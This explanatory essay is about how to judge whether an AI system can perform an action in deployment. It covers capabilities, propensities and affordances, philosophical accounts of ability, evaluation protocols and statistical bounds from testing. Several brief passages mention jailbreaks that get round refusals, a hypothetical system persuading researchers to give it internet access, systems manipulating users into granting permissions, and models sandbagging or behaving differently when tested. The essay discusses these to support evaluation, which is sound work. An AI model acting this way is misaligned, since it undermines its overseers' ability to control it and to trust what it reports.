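# Judging whether an AI system can perform a given action in deployment

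## What it means to say an AI system can do something

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems often have to decide whether a system can perform a particular action in the place where people will use it. A hospital may need to know whether a system can draft discharge letters inside its own records software. A regulator may need to know whether a chatbot can guide a novice through a cyberattack. Both usually start from the results of tests run elsewhere, with different instructions and tools. Performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evaluation gap".

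Some of that gap is a matter of fact, and better tests would narrow it. Some of it comes from the word "can". The sentence "this system can do X" may make any of four claims:

1. The model inside the system could do X under ideal conditions, with the best instructions, tools and extra training anyone could give it.
2. The system could do X as it stands, with the tools and access it now has.
3. The system lacks something it needs for X, but could obtain it by using what it has.
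4. The system will do X, at some rate, in ordinary use.

People often have evidence that a system can do something in one sense when they need evidence that it can in another. A model may do very well at an action under ideal conditions but be deployed in a product without access to the necessary software. A product may have everything the action requires but almost never perform it. Inferring ability from ordinary use is safer. If a system does X in ordinary use, it could do X with what it had or obtained there, however badly it did in the laboratory.

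### Models, systems and deployments

A model is the trained network. A system is the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated steps. A safeguard is a measure that restricts what a deployed system does, such as training to refuse certain requests or a filter on outputs. Deployment here means the setting in which people use the system, with its real users, inputs, tools and limits.

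An AI system's abilities depend on more than the model inside it. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a paper by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues from Apollo Research, gives the example of a model with no skill at cyberattacks. If a developer puts the documentation for attack software into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every user's message, the system may gain a dangerous skill even though nobody has retrained the model. A database from which the system retrieves documents can have the same effect. A test of the model alone can therefore understate or overstate what the system can do, because added documents may increase its abilities and a filter may limit them. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) makes a parallel argument about alignment, a system's tendency to act in line with human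 intentions.

Usage varies. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, also applies the word "model" to versions with different tools and safeguards. Much of what Sharkey and colleagues would call a system is a model version in the Code, so readers need to check which of the two a writer means by "the model".

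### Ability under stated conditions

A capability, or ability, is what a model or system succeeds at when its behaviour is directed at the task. Careful definitions add a condition. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capability by the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines it relative to a stated evaluation protocol, partly to avoid guesses about a model's inner workings.

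*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions an evaluator should report. They include how the model is accessed (through a raw programming interface or a consumer assistant), the sampling settings, the tools, the limit on text or queries, and the hardware. These are background conditions, meaning everything about a test other than the model and the task. Two evaluators who reach opposite findings about the same model may both be right if one set a limit ten times higher on text or queries.

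Saying that a system "can" do something also involves a separate choice about how often it must succeed. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real-world use, restricts capabilities to what a model can do "reliably". Sharkey and colleagues refer more permissively to behaviours that a system could exhibit. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt. An office manager would say that it cannot do the task. But someone who can make 300 attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, about 0.95, of getting at least one success. The system is capable enough for that person's purposes if they can recognise a success and lose nothing from the failures.

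Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance through prompting, added software or further training. It gives "under ideal conditions" a practical meaning, but an imperfect one because nobody can try every prompt or course of training. The Code of Practice covers only the range that elicitation "can likely" attain.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Sharkey and colleagues sort abilities by the affordances they depend on. For an AI system, an affordance is a resource or opportunity for acting that its environment provides, such as internet access or a payment tool. The term comes from the psychologist Gibson, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates it with a chair, which an adult can sit on and a toddler can climb.

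A system's absolute capabilities are what it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities are what it could do with its present affordances and those it could obtain by using them.

Three examples from the paper show how a system can have a capability in one sense but lack it in another. A trained system in cold storage, with no computer running it, has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot, but that capability is neither contextual nor reachable until someone loads the system. A system that could browse the web but has no internet connection lacks browsing as a contextual capability. A language model may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, the addition is reachable because the model can use an online calculator.

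Every contextual capability is reachable, and every reachable capability is absolute. Training on a fixed body of text may greatly expand a system's absolute capabilities, even though all it can do during training is output predictions for the current batch of data. New tools, by contrast, widen the contextual and reachable sets but leave the absolute set unchanged. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine every proposed expansion of a system's affordances, even when the model stays the same. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also includes access to additional tools among the changes that can oblige a developer to update its safety report.

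In the calculator example, the browser is already available, yet addition is classed as a reachable capability rather than a contextual one, presumably because the system must first find the calculator. But most work by AI agents consists of such steps, so the boundary between contextual and reachable depends on how much an assessor counts as one action. The definition of reachable capabilities also covers whatever the system could "eventually" make available, with no limit on time, cost or likelihood, so an assessor who wants a usable answer has to set those limits.

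Absolute capability also differs from performance under ideal conditions. Sharkey and colleagues define absolute capabilities by holding the system fixed and varying its surroundings. They count the system prompt as part of the system, so a different prompt makes a different system with different absolute capabilities. What a model could do under ideal conditions is a wider question, because it involves varying the prompt and the training too. Scaffolds can change both the surroundings and the system, since the program around the model changes its affordances and the scaffold's prompts change the system.

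A system may also obtain new affordances through people. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a highly capable system that can interact with the world only by exchanging messages with researchers through a single terminal. Its contextual capabilities are small, but its reachable capabilities are larger if it can persuade the researchers to connect it to the internet. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, distinguish affordances from permissions, which are the authorisations a system has to use its abilities through those affordances. For example, an assistant might have a working payment tool but permission to spend only €50. Stix and colleagues advise planners to account for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances or permissions.

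### What a system tends to do

A propensity is a measurable tendency to behave one way rather than another when both are possible. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which usually refused requests for harmful or discriminatory text. Users could still obtain the text with a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets round such refusals, which shows that the model was able to write it but had a propensity not to.

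Sometimes a model's response is neither a success nor a failure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) includes a test item that offers a model $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5. A model that takes the certain $10 may be averse to risk rather than bad at arithmetic. A propensity to choose some outcomes or tasks over others is a preference, which doesn't imply that the model has feelings.

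The Code of Practice usefully treats capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk, but it lists "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity. Under the definitions used here, a system that garbles one letter in twenty whenever it attempts the task has a limited ability, however often it tends to make the attempt. An old philosophical analysis separates ability from propensity in the same way, holding that an agent can do something if it would succeed if it tried.

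Ability and propensity also require different evidence. An evaluator can show that a system has a dangerous ability by finding one setting in which the system exercises it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that establishing a propensity is much harder, because the evaluator needs to test all the relevant settings or a representative sample of them. Showing that a system lacks an ability is harder still, because behavioural tests cannot conclusively show that something is outside a system's absolute capabilities.

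### An invented example: the accounts assistant

In this invented example, a company's accounts assistant is a language model with access to incoming invoices and a payment tool. In a test, staff instruct it to pay 100 invoices, and it pays 95 correctly. In daily use, it asks a manager for approval on 98 of every 100 invoices and pays the other two without asking.

Its success rate when it tries is 0.95. The rate at which it correctly pays an invoice without approval is a product of two numbers:

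P(correct unapproved payment) = P(pays without asking) × P(correct, given that it pays without asking) = 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019

The product, 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019, is 19 invoices in 1,000. The 0.95 comes from the test, in which staff had ordered the payments, so it applies here only if the assistant's chance of success does not depend on why it tried to pay. It might well depend on that. If the assistant skips the approval request only for simple invoices from familiar suppliers, its success on those could be close to 1, and the rate of correct payments without approval close to 0.02. If it skips the request mainly when it has misread an invoice as already approved, and then gets half the payments wrong, that rate is 0.01. Under the original assumption, it also makes wrong payments without approval at a rate of 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one per 1,000 invoices, and the company's auditor may care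 about that figure most.

If the manager approves every request and the assistant's success rate stays at 0.95 after approval, the assistant pays 95 invoices in 100 correctly. The company can truthfully report 95% as the share of invoices the assistant pays correctly, or 1.9% as the share it pays correctly on its own.

The assistant might instead be required to request approval. Sharkey and colleagues mention guardrails that make a system obtain human permission before it uses financial resources. If the payment tool rejects every payment without a manager's code, the assistant no longer has the contextual capability to make unapproved payments, and a log full of requests is weak evidence of its propensities. A reader of the log might not notice whether the requests were compulsory, because the log shows repeated requests either way.

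Now the company removes the payment tool but leaves the assistant its email account, and a clerk in the finance office pays invoices on request. The assistant has lost the contextual capability to make a payment itself. Payment is still reachable, by way of the clerk. (One could object that getting an invoice paid is still a contextual capability, since the email account is already there. That is true, and a company worried about its money should ask about getting invoices paid and not only about operating a payment tool.)

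Neither of the earlier figures applies to the email route. The 0.95 covered both reading invoices and operating the tool, while the email route requires only reading them, plus a clerk who may catch errors or add some. The system's habit of asking for approval, which used to hold back unapproved payments, will now cause them if a clerk treats the request as an instruction to pay.

### Which error matters

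Carro and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Burden and others, observe that developers and regulators use capability tests to determine whether a system is safe to deploy, while adopters use them to see whether it can automate particular tasks. Which mistakes are serious therefore depends on who is using the test.

Buyers mainly worry about overestimating what a system can do. A company might read "95%" on a product sheet, reassign its accounts staff, and then find a queue of approval requests instead of the automation it paid for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that tests before deployment often seem to overstate practical usefulness because they do not capture the full complexity of real tasks. Buyers therefore need evidence of what the system, as sold, will do with their own invoices and tools.

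A safety assessor mainly fears underestimating ability. If the assessor wrongly concludes that a system cannot help with an attack, attackers may be the ones who discover the error. According to the report, models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, which could allow dangerous capabilities to go undetected. For example, a model could sandbag, or strategically underperform on an evaluation. The assessor therefore has to consider the affordances the system could obtain as well as those it has now and, where outsiders could retrain or re-equip the model, how it would perform under ideal conditions.

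Two people who agree on all the facts can have good reason to treat the same system differently, because a mistake may have different consequences for each of them. Let p be the probability, on the evidence, that the system can perform the action. The expected loss from acting as if it can is (1 − p) times the loss from a mistaken "it can", and the expected loss from acting as if it cannot is p times the loss from a mistaken "it cannot". If a mistaken "it can" is nine times as bad for a buyer as the opposite mistake, the buyer should rely on the system only when p exceeds 0.9. An assessor for whom the losses are reversed should treat the system as able once p exceeds 0.1. At p = 0.5, the buyer should therefore act as if the system cannot perform the action, and the assessor should act as if it can.

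Evaluators therefore need to settle the purpose of a test before choosing the test. Guidance for third-party evaluators from the international network NAAIMES (2026) pairs the choice of evaluations with the evaluation's objectives. Choosing a test is hardest when one organisation has both purposes. The company with the accounts assistant worries that the assistant will fail to pay invoices and also that it will pay them unasked. A low score on a quick test with a plain prompt and few tools may be a suitably cautious estimate of whether the assistant will pay invoices when asked, but it would falsely reassure the company that the assistant won't pay them unasked.

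## Philosophical accounts of ability applied to AI models

Philosophers have long argued about the meaning of "can", mostly because they wanted to know whether people act freely. One of their most influential answers is the conditional analysis, which holds that an agent can do something if and only if it would do it if it tried. This is useful for judging whether a system that declined a task could have done it. But the analysis has a well-known difficulty with agents that would succeed if they tried but cannot bring themselves to try, and a model with thorough refusal training looks a lot like such an agent.

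### The conditional analysis

G. E. Moore's *Ethics* (1912) contrasts actions "any one of which we could do, if we chose" with actions that we could not do even if we chose to. In this sense, someone who stays in a chair could have stood up but could not have jumped over the house. Moore thought the contrast would hold even if nobody could ever have chosen differently.

"Choose" turned out to be a poor verb for the purpose. As Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, recounts, critics pointed out that people do some things without any prior choice, and sometimes choose to do a thing, fail, and were able to do it all the same. Later philosophers considered "want", "intend" and "will", and most came to prefer "try":

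S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

In most of these accounts, trying to do something is doing whatever one takes to be necessary for it, rather than a mental event that comes before the action. So a driver who turns the key in a car with a flat battery has tried to start it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) observes that this formula fits most ordinary cases, and that anyone who rejects it should explain why it comes so close. But it handles chance badly. If a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, the conditional is false of her on that occasion, yet she presumably had the ability to make the putt. Luck can also produce success without ability. The 2020 version of the entry quotes Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and cannot do it again.

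According to Romy Jaster's "success view", an agent has the ability to perform an action if it succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to perform the action. An evaluator who runs 100 trials and reports a success rate is estimating something close to this proportion, and has to decide which situations are relevant and what proportion is high enough.

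A defender of the conditional analysis can answer the golfer example differently, by distinguishing general (or generic) ability from specific ability. Schwarz, in *General ability as generic ability?*, gives the example of a pianist in a cell with no piano. The pianist has the general ability to play, which roughly requires the right internal constitution, but lacks the specific ability, which also requires suitable circumstances. The golfer also has the general ability to make such putts, even if she lacked the specific ability to make that one. Specific ability is close to what the previous section called contextual capability.

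J. L. Austin, whom Kittle quotes, noticed that "can" sometimes refers only to opportunity. In that sense, a chatbot with a working payment tool "can" pay an invoice even if it misreads every invoice it receives. A list of a system's tools and permissions establishes only that the system has the opportunity to act.

### Agents that cannot bring themselves to try

Keith Lehrer published the best-known objection to the conditional analysis in 1968. He imagined being offered a bowl of small red sweets while having a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. It is true that he would take a sweet if he chose to, so the analysis implies that he can. But the aversion makes him "utterly unable to touch one," as he writes in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

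One reply is that there are two kinds of ability, psychological and non-psychological, and that the conditional analysis describes only the non-psychological kind. The encyclopedia rejects this as an account of the ordinary idea of ability, which seems to include both. The reply is more plausible for AI systems, because people who assess them often want to separate what a system has the skill to do from what its training inclines it to do. They need to say which of the two they are reporting.

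Roderick Chisholm, who raised much the same objection as Lehrer, tried to repair the analysis by also requiring that nothing be causally sufficient to stop the agent from trying. This condition works badly for software. If a developer sets a language model always to produce its highest-scoring next word, the model and the input together determine the whole output. Every refusal then has a sufficient cause, so under Chisholm's condition the model could do only what it actually does.

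Christopher Peacocke's repair, described in the 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, requires that trying be a "close" possibility. A possibility is distant if we can reasonably rely on its not happening. Lehrer's imagined self has a permanent aversion, so trying is not a close possibility for him and he lacks the ability. The entry gives a counterexample in which the aversion is an unpredictable, passing mood. Someone in that mood might easily not have been in it, so trying is a close possibility, but while the mood lasts they are as unable to take a sweet as Lehrer was. Peacocke's proposal therefore fails as a definition of ability, but safety assessors can still usefully ask whether they can reasonably rely on a system not to try.

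In *Agentive Modals* (2016), Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan changed what the agent has to try. On their analysis, John can swim across the river if there is a practically available action such that he swims across if he tries to do it. In Lehrer's example, whether the agent can take a sweet depends on whether any action that would end with a sweet in his hand is practically available to him. One objection, given in the encyclopedia, is that "practically available" is itself a notion of ability, which the proposal leaves unexplained.

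Other philosophers compare abilities to dispositions such as fragility. A glass full of packing foam is still fragile, although it would not break if struck, because the foam "masks" the disposition. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue that these accounts share some of the problems of the conditional analysis. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026), a proposal for comparing what different artificial systems register and act on, nevertheless treats abilities as dispositions to succeed.

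### What an account of model ability has to explain

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply the conditional analysis to machine learning. Roughly, they propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

The quotation marks are there because it is doubtful that a model tries to do anything. The encyclopedia reserves the word "ability" for agents. Kittle replies, in effect, that people also speak this way about things without minds, as when they say that a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture or that an asteroid can cause a mass extinction. He also counts such examples against any analysis based on trying, because things without minds cannot try. Harding and Sharadin avoid the difficulty by keeping the "if" but replacing trying with a condition about the best explanation of the model's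 output. They say it does not matter whether meeting this condition counts as trying.

Harding and Sharadin also define a language model narrowly, as only the mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score. They treat the prompt, the method of choosing a token from the scores, and any filter on the output as background conditions. Sharkey and colleagues say that a system may gain a dangerous skill from attack-software documentation in its prompt. Harding and Sharadin's definition instead implies that a model able to use the documentation already had the ability, because there was some set of background conditions in which it would succeed.

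Their three requirements respond to the faults of a very simple test, which asks a model one question under one set of conditions and credits it with the ability if it answers correctly. They illustrate these faults with an invented character, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

Kevin might judge one vase correctly by luck, so an account of ability has to require *reliability*. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary model that picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including the right answer to any question, but hardly any claims about its abilities are true. How much reliability to require depends on the task. For hate speech, they note, people may worry if the model produces it in even one situation.

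Kevin might also fail because the room is dark or because he is distracted, but neither would take away his expertise. Harding and Sharadin therefore require an account of ability to separate *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, what the agent does on an occasion. Language models perform very differently under different prompts, sampling methods and ways of dividing text into tokens. On this view, these differences don't change a model's competence if the model itself stays the same.

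Chen and colleagues (2021) had used a similar idea in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper in which OpenAI presented Codex, a model that writes computer programs. An appendix on alignment gives two conditions, either of which is enough to call a model capable of a task. The first is that someone can get the model to do the task with a technique that draws on what is already latent in the model, such as better prompting or further training on far less data than the original training used. The second is that the model is capable of some other task that requires doing this one. These conditions can establish ability but cannot rule it out, since a model may fail to meet them only because nobody has found the right prompt. Harding and Sharadin are a little stricter about further training. They regard the retrained model as a new model, so its success is only indirect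 evidence about the old one, though good evidence if the retraining took few resources.

The remaining requirement is *non-coincidence*. Reliable success is not enough for ability, although many practitioners, according to Harding and Sharadin, assume that a model can do something if there are background conditions in which it does it reliably. Suppose Kevin has seen every vase in the test before and memorised the labels, or is sorting the vases by their state of repair, and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. He gets every vase right without being able to detect forgeries.

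A language model can score well on a test by using shortcuts or memorising the questions. Harding and Sharadin cite work by McCoy and others on BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when the researchers wrote examples in which those rules gave the wrong answer. Another group found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

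### Testing whether a model is trying

Harding and Sharadin add the conditional to exclude coincidences. On their definition, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across the test questions when it tries to do X. "Trying to do X" is their shorthand for when the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing X.

They offer a behavioural test for this. A model's output counts as an attempt at X if it meets two conditions:

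- The output changes when the evaluator makes a change to the input that matters to X.
- The output stays the same when the evaluator makes a change that does not matter to X.

The worked example is addition. A user asks for 23 + 34, and the model answers 57. Changing 23 to 24 changes the sum, so a model that is adding should give a different answer. Rewording the question as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" leaves the sum the same, so a model that is adding should still answer 57.

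Now suppose the user first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is. The model again answers correctly, but it still answers 57 when the evaluator changes 23 to 24, so it was not adding. Or suppose the user tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to output 57. Changing 23 to 24 may well change the answer, as it would if the model were adding. But replacing "+" with "plus" may also change the answer, which would show that the model was not adding, since the sum is the same.

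An evaluator can also test a rival explanation, that the model is repeating a number on instruction. If it is, changing the 57 in the instruction should change the model's answer, but replacing the word "output" with "say" should not.

A model can pass the test and still give wrong answers. Suppose it answers 58 to the original question, 58 to the reworded one and 59 when 23 becomes 24, all too high by one. Under this test, the model counts as trying to add and failing. That is sensible if the model is bad at arithmetic, but a model that deliberately added one to every sum would give the same answers, and an evaluator would record its deliberate errors as failed attempts.

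The test can also mistake a refusal for an attempt. A model might answer, "I won't add 23 and 34." The output becomes "I won't add 24 and 34" if the evaluator changes 23 to 24, and stays the same if the evaluator rewords the question. Both conditions hold, although the model has declined. Harding and Sharadin's definition still gives the right result, because declining explains the output better than adding does. An evaluator should therefore compare the model's answers rather than the whole text, and check whether refusal better explains the output.

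Harding and Sharadin acknowledge other limits. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there are few irrelevant changes to make. It can be unclear how much an evaluator must reword a question to stop the model from reciting a memorised answer. And because behaviour alone never fully settles which explanation is best, they expect that some cases will require researchers to examine the model's internal workings.

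### The evaluation protocol

With a test for trying in hand, Harding and Sharadin propose a protocol in five steps:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and prepare many test questions for it.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Turn each question into an input, run it through the model and collect the output.
4. Apply a test for trying, fixed in advance, to every output. Throw away the outputs that were not attempts at X.
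5. If there is some set of background conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the questions where it tries, conclude that it can do X. If there is none, conclude that it cannot.

Fixing the test in advance stops an evaluator from deciding, after seeing a wrong answer, that the model was not really trying.

The positive conclusion in step 5 needs care because an evaluator who tries many sets of background conditions and keeps the best is likely to pick one under which the model did well by chance. For example, if a model succeeds half the time when it tries, and makes two independent attempts under each of 20 sets of conditions, the probability that it succeeds both times under at least one set is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or about 0.997. The evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing the best conditions on one batch of questions and measuring success on another.

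The negative conclusion is even weaker, because the definition covers every possible set of background conditions and the evaluator has tried only some of them. To conclude that the model cannot do X, the evaluator also has to argue that no better conditions exist or that nobody will be able to supply them.

Under the protocol, comparing two models on identical prompts can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one may hold the other back. Harding and Sharadin recommend finding the conditions in which each model does best, subject to the test for trying, which excludes a prompt that simply contains the answers. This is a fair way to compare competence, but a buyer who intends to use one standard prompt for everything would learn more from a comparison with that prompt.

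### Ability in a particular deployment

All of this concerns generic ability. Harding and Sharadin accept that people often care more about what a model can do where they will use it, and they adjust the protocol for this in three ways.

The test questions should resemble those the model will receive in deployment. If a model will mostly classify reviews of romantic comedies as favourable or unfavourable, such reviews should make up a large share of the test. To test addition, an evaluator needs to know which pairs of numbers will come up and how large an error users can tolerate.

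The evaluator should hold fixed the *background conditions* that will be fixed in deployment. People who use a commercial model through a web page can usually change only what they type, because the developer controls everything else. In some customer-service products, users only choose from a menu, and the software writes the prompt.

In the test for trying, the evaluator should change the input only in ways the model could encounter in deployment. If every customer writes in English, it does not matter that the model answers poorly in Finnish.

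With these adjustments, a coincidence can count as an ability. A model that has memorised the answers to a set of questions lacks the generic ability to work them out. If it will never meet a question outside the set, Harding and Sharadin credit it with the specific ability to answer them in that deployment. Kevin could likewise do his job at an auction house that handled only vases he had seen before. The model has this specific ability only as long as no new questions arrive, so an evaluator who relies on it should state that condition and check whether it still holds.

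The adjustments can also take an ability away. Harding and Sharadin consider a filter that catches every harmful output of a certain kind before it reaches the user. Real filters are imperfect, but with a perfect one, they say, the model keeps its generic ability and lacks the deployment-specific one. The filter masks the ability as the packing foam masks the fragility of the glass. To reach this verdict with the protocol, an evaluator has to judge whether the model tried by what it wrote before the filter acted, and whether it succeeded by what the user received. If the evaluator sees only what the user sees, every output is a filter notice, which doesn't count as an attempt, and step 4 discards them all.

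### Models that refuse

Suppose a model receives 100 requests to do X, refuses 98 and correctly carries out the other two. If refusals count as failures, its success rate is 2%. Harding and Sharadin's protocol excludes the refusals, which leaves two successes in two attempts, so the model may count as able to do X.

Two successes in two attempts are weak evidence for that. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 16% to 100%, and a model with a 16% success rate would still succeed on both attempts about once in 40 times. The two attempts may also be unrepresentative, because a model may attempt only the easiest requests. Harding and Sharadin say that confidence in the result should depend on how many outputs the evaluator discarded, and they advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions. They set no minimum number of attempts.

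Discarding refusals makes sense if a model's preferences affect how often it attempts a task but not how well it performs when it does. Harding and Sharadin argue that this is broadly true of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's outputs to make some kinds of output more likely. This training changes the model only slightly compared with its original training, a modest amount of further training can undo it, and suitable prompts can bypass it. They infer that, for most tasks, it makes the model try less often without removing the ability. These are good reasons to expect this of typical training, but tests on a particular model are still needed to establish whether its skill survived.

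The opposing view is that a system with a settled refusal to perform an action cannot perform it in practice. This is Lehrer's objection, applied to a model instead of the man and his sweets. If a system will never do X, whatever anyone asks, nobody will be helped or harmed by its doing X. Harding and Sharadin largely concede the point for the extreme case. If training worked so well that a model would never try to produce hate speech, even when given the most ingenious prompt, they think we would want to say that it had lost the ability, and they admit that their analysis may imply the opposite.

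Their suggested repair borrows the idea of a practically available action from Mandelkern and colleagues. They propose that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce some text that counts as performing it. This makes availability measurable, which it wasn't in the original proposal, but it also makes availability a matter of degree that depends on the sampling method. Many common methods exclude the least likely tokens, while sampling from the full distribution leaves even very unlikely texts with a tiny probability. Someone still has to decide what probability is low enough to ignore, and the answer will depend on the harm and on how many people will be asking.

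The model with 98 refusals did X twice, so its refusal is not settled and nobody can rely on it not to try. The implications for users depend on how the refusals arise. The model may have a 2% chance of agreeing to any request, in which case a user who sends the same request 100 times has a probability of about 0.87 (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one attempt. Or it may always agree to two particular requests and never to the other 98, in which case repeating a refused request doesn't help and a user has to find the right wording. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by sending each request several times.

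A model that declines all 100 is harder to judge, because step 4 discards every output and leaves nothing to assess. The sensible next step is to change the background conditions until the model starts trying. If a different prompt is enough, and users can write their own prompts, then users can get past the refusal, and the model has the ability in that deployment as well as in general. If only retraining is enough, the answer depends on who can retrain the model. A company that lets anyone download its model should assume that somebody will retrain it. If the company instead keeps the model on its own servers and limits users to a fixed menu of questions, it can reasonably say that the deployed system will not do X, while admitting that the underlying model probably could.

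The view that ability survives refusal is the better guide to what the model can do. For a deployment, the view that refusal removes ability is sometimes better, but only if the system would keep refusing in every situation it could encounter. Repeated refusals of polite, direct requests are poor evidence that it would.

Harding and Sharadin recommend measuring and reporting a model's propensity to try when the question is how often it will do something in practice. For the model in the example, an evaluator would report two attempts in 100 requests and two successes in two attempts, rather than a success rate of 2% or 100%. The wording of a report matters too. Boylan and Schultheis argue in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis* that saying someone "was able to" do something on a particular occasion presupposes that they tried. If they are right, an evaluator who writes that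 a system "was not able to" complete a task it had declined wrongly implies that it tried.

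## What a limited number of tests can establish about deployment

Unless it happened by chance, a success shows that a system can do a task under the conditions of the test, but a failure may be due to a flaw in the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a system's abilities but not an upper bound.

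One example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. After a research effort called Project Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, the model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

The limit of the model's ability was far above 5%. But 5% fairly described the model with its original scaffold, and that is the relevant figure for a product whose users cannot change the scaffold. Repeated failure under fixed conditions is good evidence that success is rare under those conditions, and an evaluator can calculate how rare.

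### When no test produces the event

Suppose an evaluator runs n independent tests, looking for an event such as a harmful answer or an unauthorised payment, and it never happens. If the event has probability p on each test, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

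p ≈ 3/n

If the action never occurs in 1,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 0.3%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one occurrence more than 95% of the time. A rate of 0.3% would still mean about 3,000 occurrences in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about three million tests without an occurrence.

The bound is not an estimate of the rate, which could be zero or could be one in 100,000. A system with a rate of one in 100,000 has a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without an event, and would then produce about ten in a million uses. Nor does the 95% mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%. That statement requires an assumption about which rates were plausible before the tests. (If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, the answer is almost the same.)

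The calculation also depends on how the evaluator ran and graded the tests. Suppose the 1,000 tests are 100 prompts, each run ten times. If each prompt either always triggers the event or never does, the repeats add no information, and the bound on the share of prompts that trigger it is 3/100, or 3%. If the 1,000 tests are independent but the grading software detects only half of the events, the bound doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

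The hardest condition to meet is that the tests resemble use. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind the evaluator left out. The tests put an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate for the other 99%, but the event could happen on every omitted request. The overall rate could then be as high as 0.99 × 0.3% + 1%, or about 1.3%, which is 13,000 events in a million uses. Further tests of the same kind could not bring this overall bound below 1%, so the evaluator would do better to test some of the omitted requests. The 0.3% bound also fails if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, or if the developer changes the system afterwards.

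### Succeeding every time and succeeding once

A system that succeeds at 90% of its tasks will complete eight in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. A system that succeeds only 10% of the time will succeed at least once in eight tries with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. The much weaker system is therefore more likely to satisfy someone who needs one success than the stronger system is to satisfy someone who needs eight.

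These two people also need different amounts of testing. A buyer who wants a 90% chance that the system completes all eight tasks needs a success rate of about 98.7% on each. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 230 tests without a failure. A safety assessor who wants at most a 1% chance that an attacker succeeds in eight tries needs the success rate on each try to be below about 0.13%. Showing that with the same confidence takes about 2,400 tests without a success.

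All of this assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to its page of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for about another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which were the only tasks where trying again would have helped.

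In the extreme case, the kind of task entirely determines whether a system succeeds. If all eight tasks are of one kind, the system with a 90% success rate has a 90% chance of completing them all, and the system with a 10% success rate has only a 10% chance of completing any. An evaluator should therefore report how results vary across tasks as well as the average.

### METR's time horizons

METR measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. It predicts that a model will succeed half the time on tasks as long as its 50% time horizon, and four times in five on tasks as long as its 80% time horizon. Neither horizon measures how long the model can work unattended.

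To find the horizons, METR runs the model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

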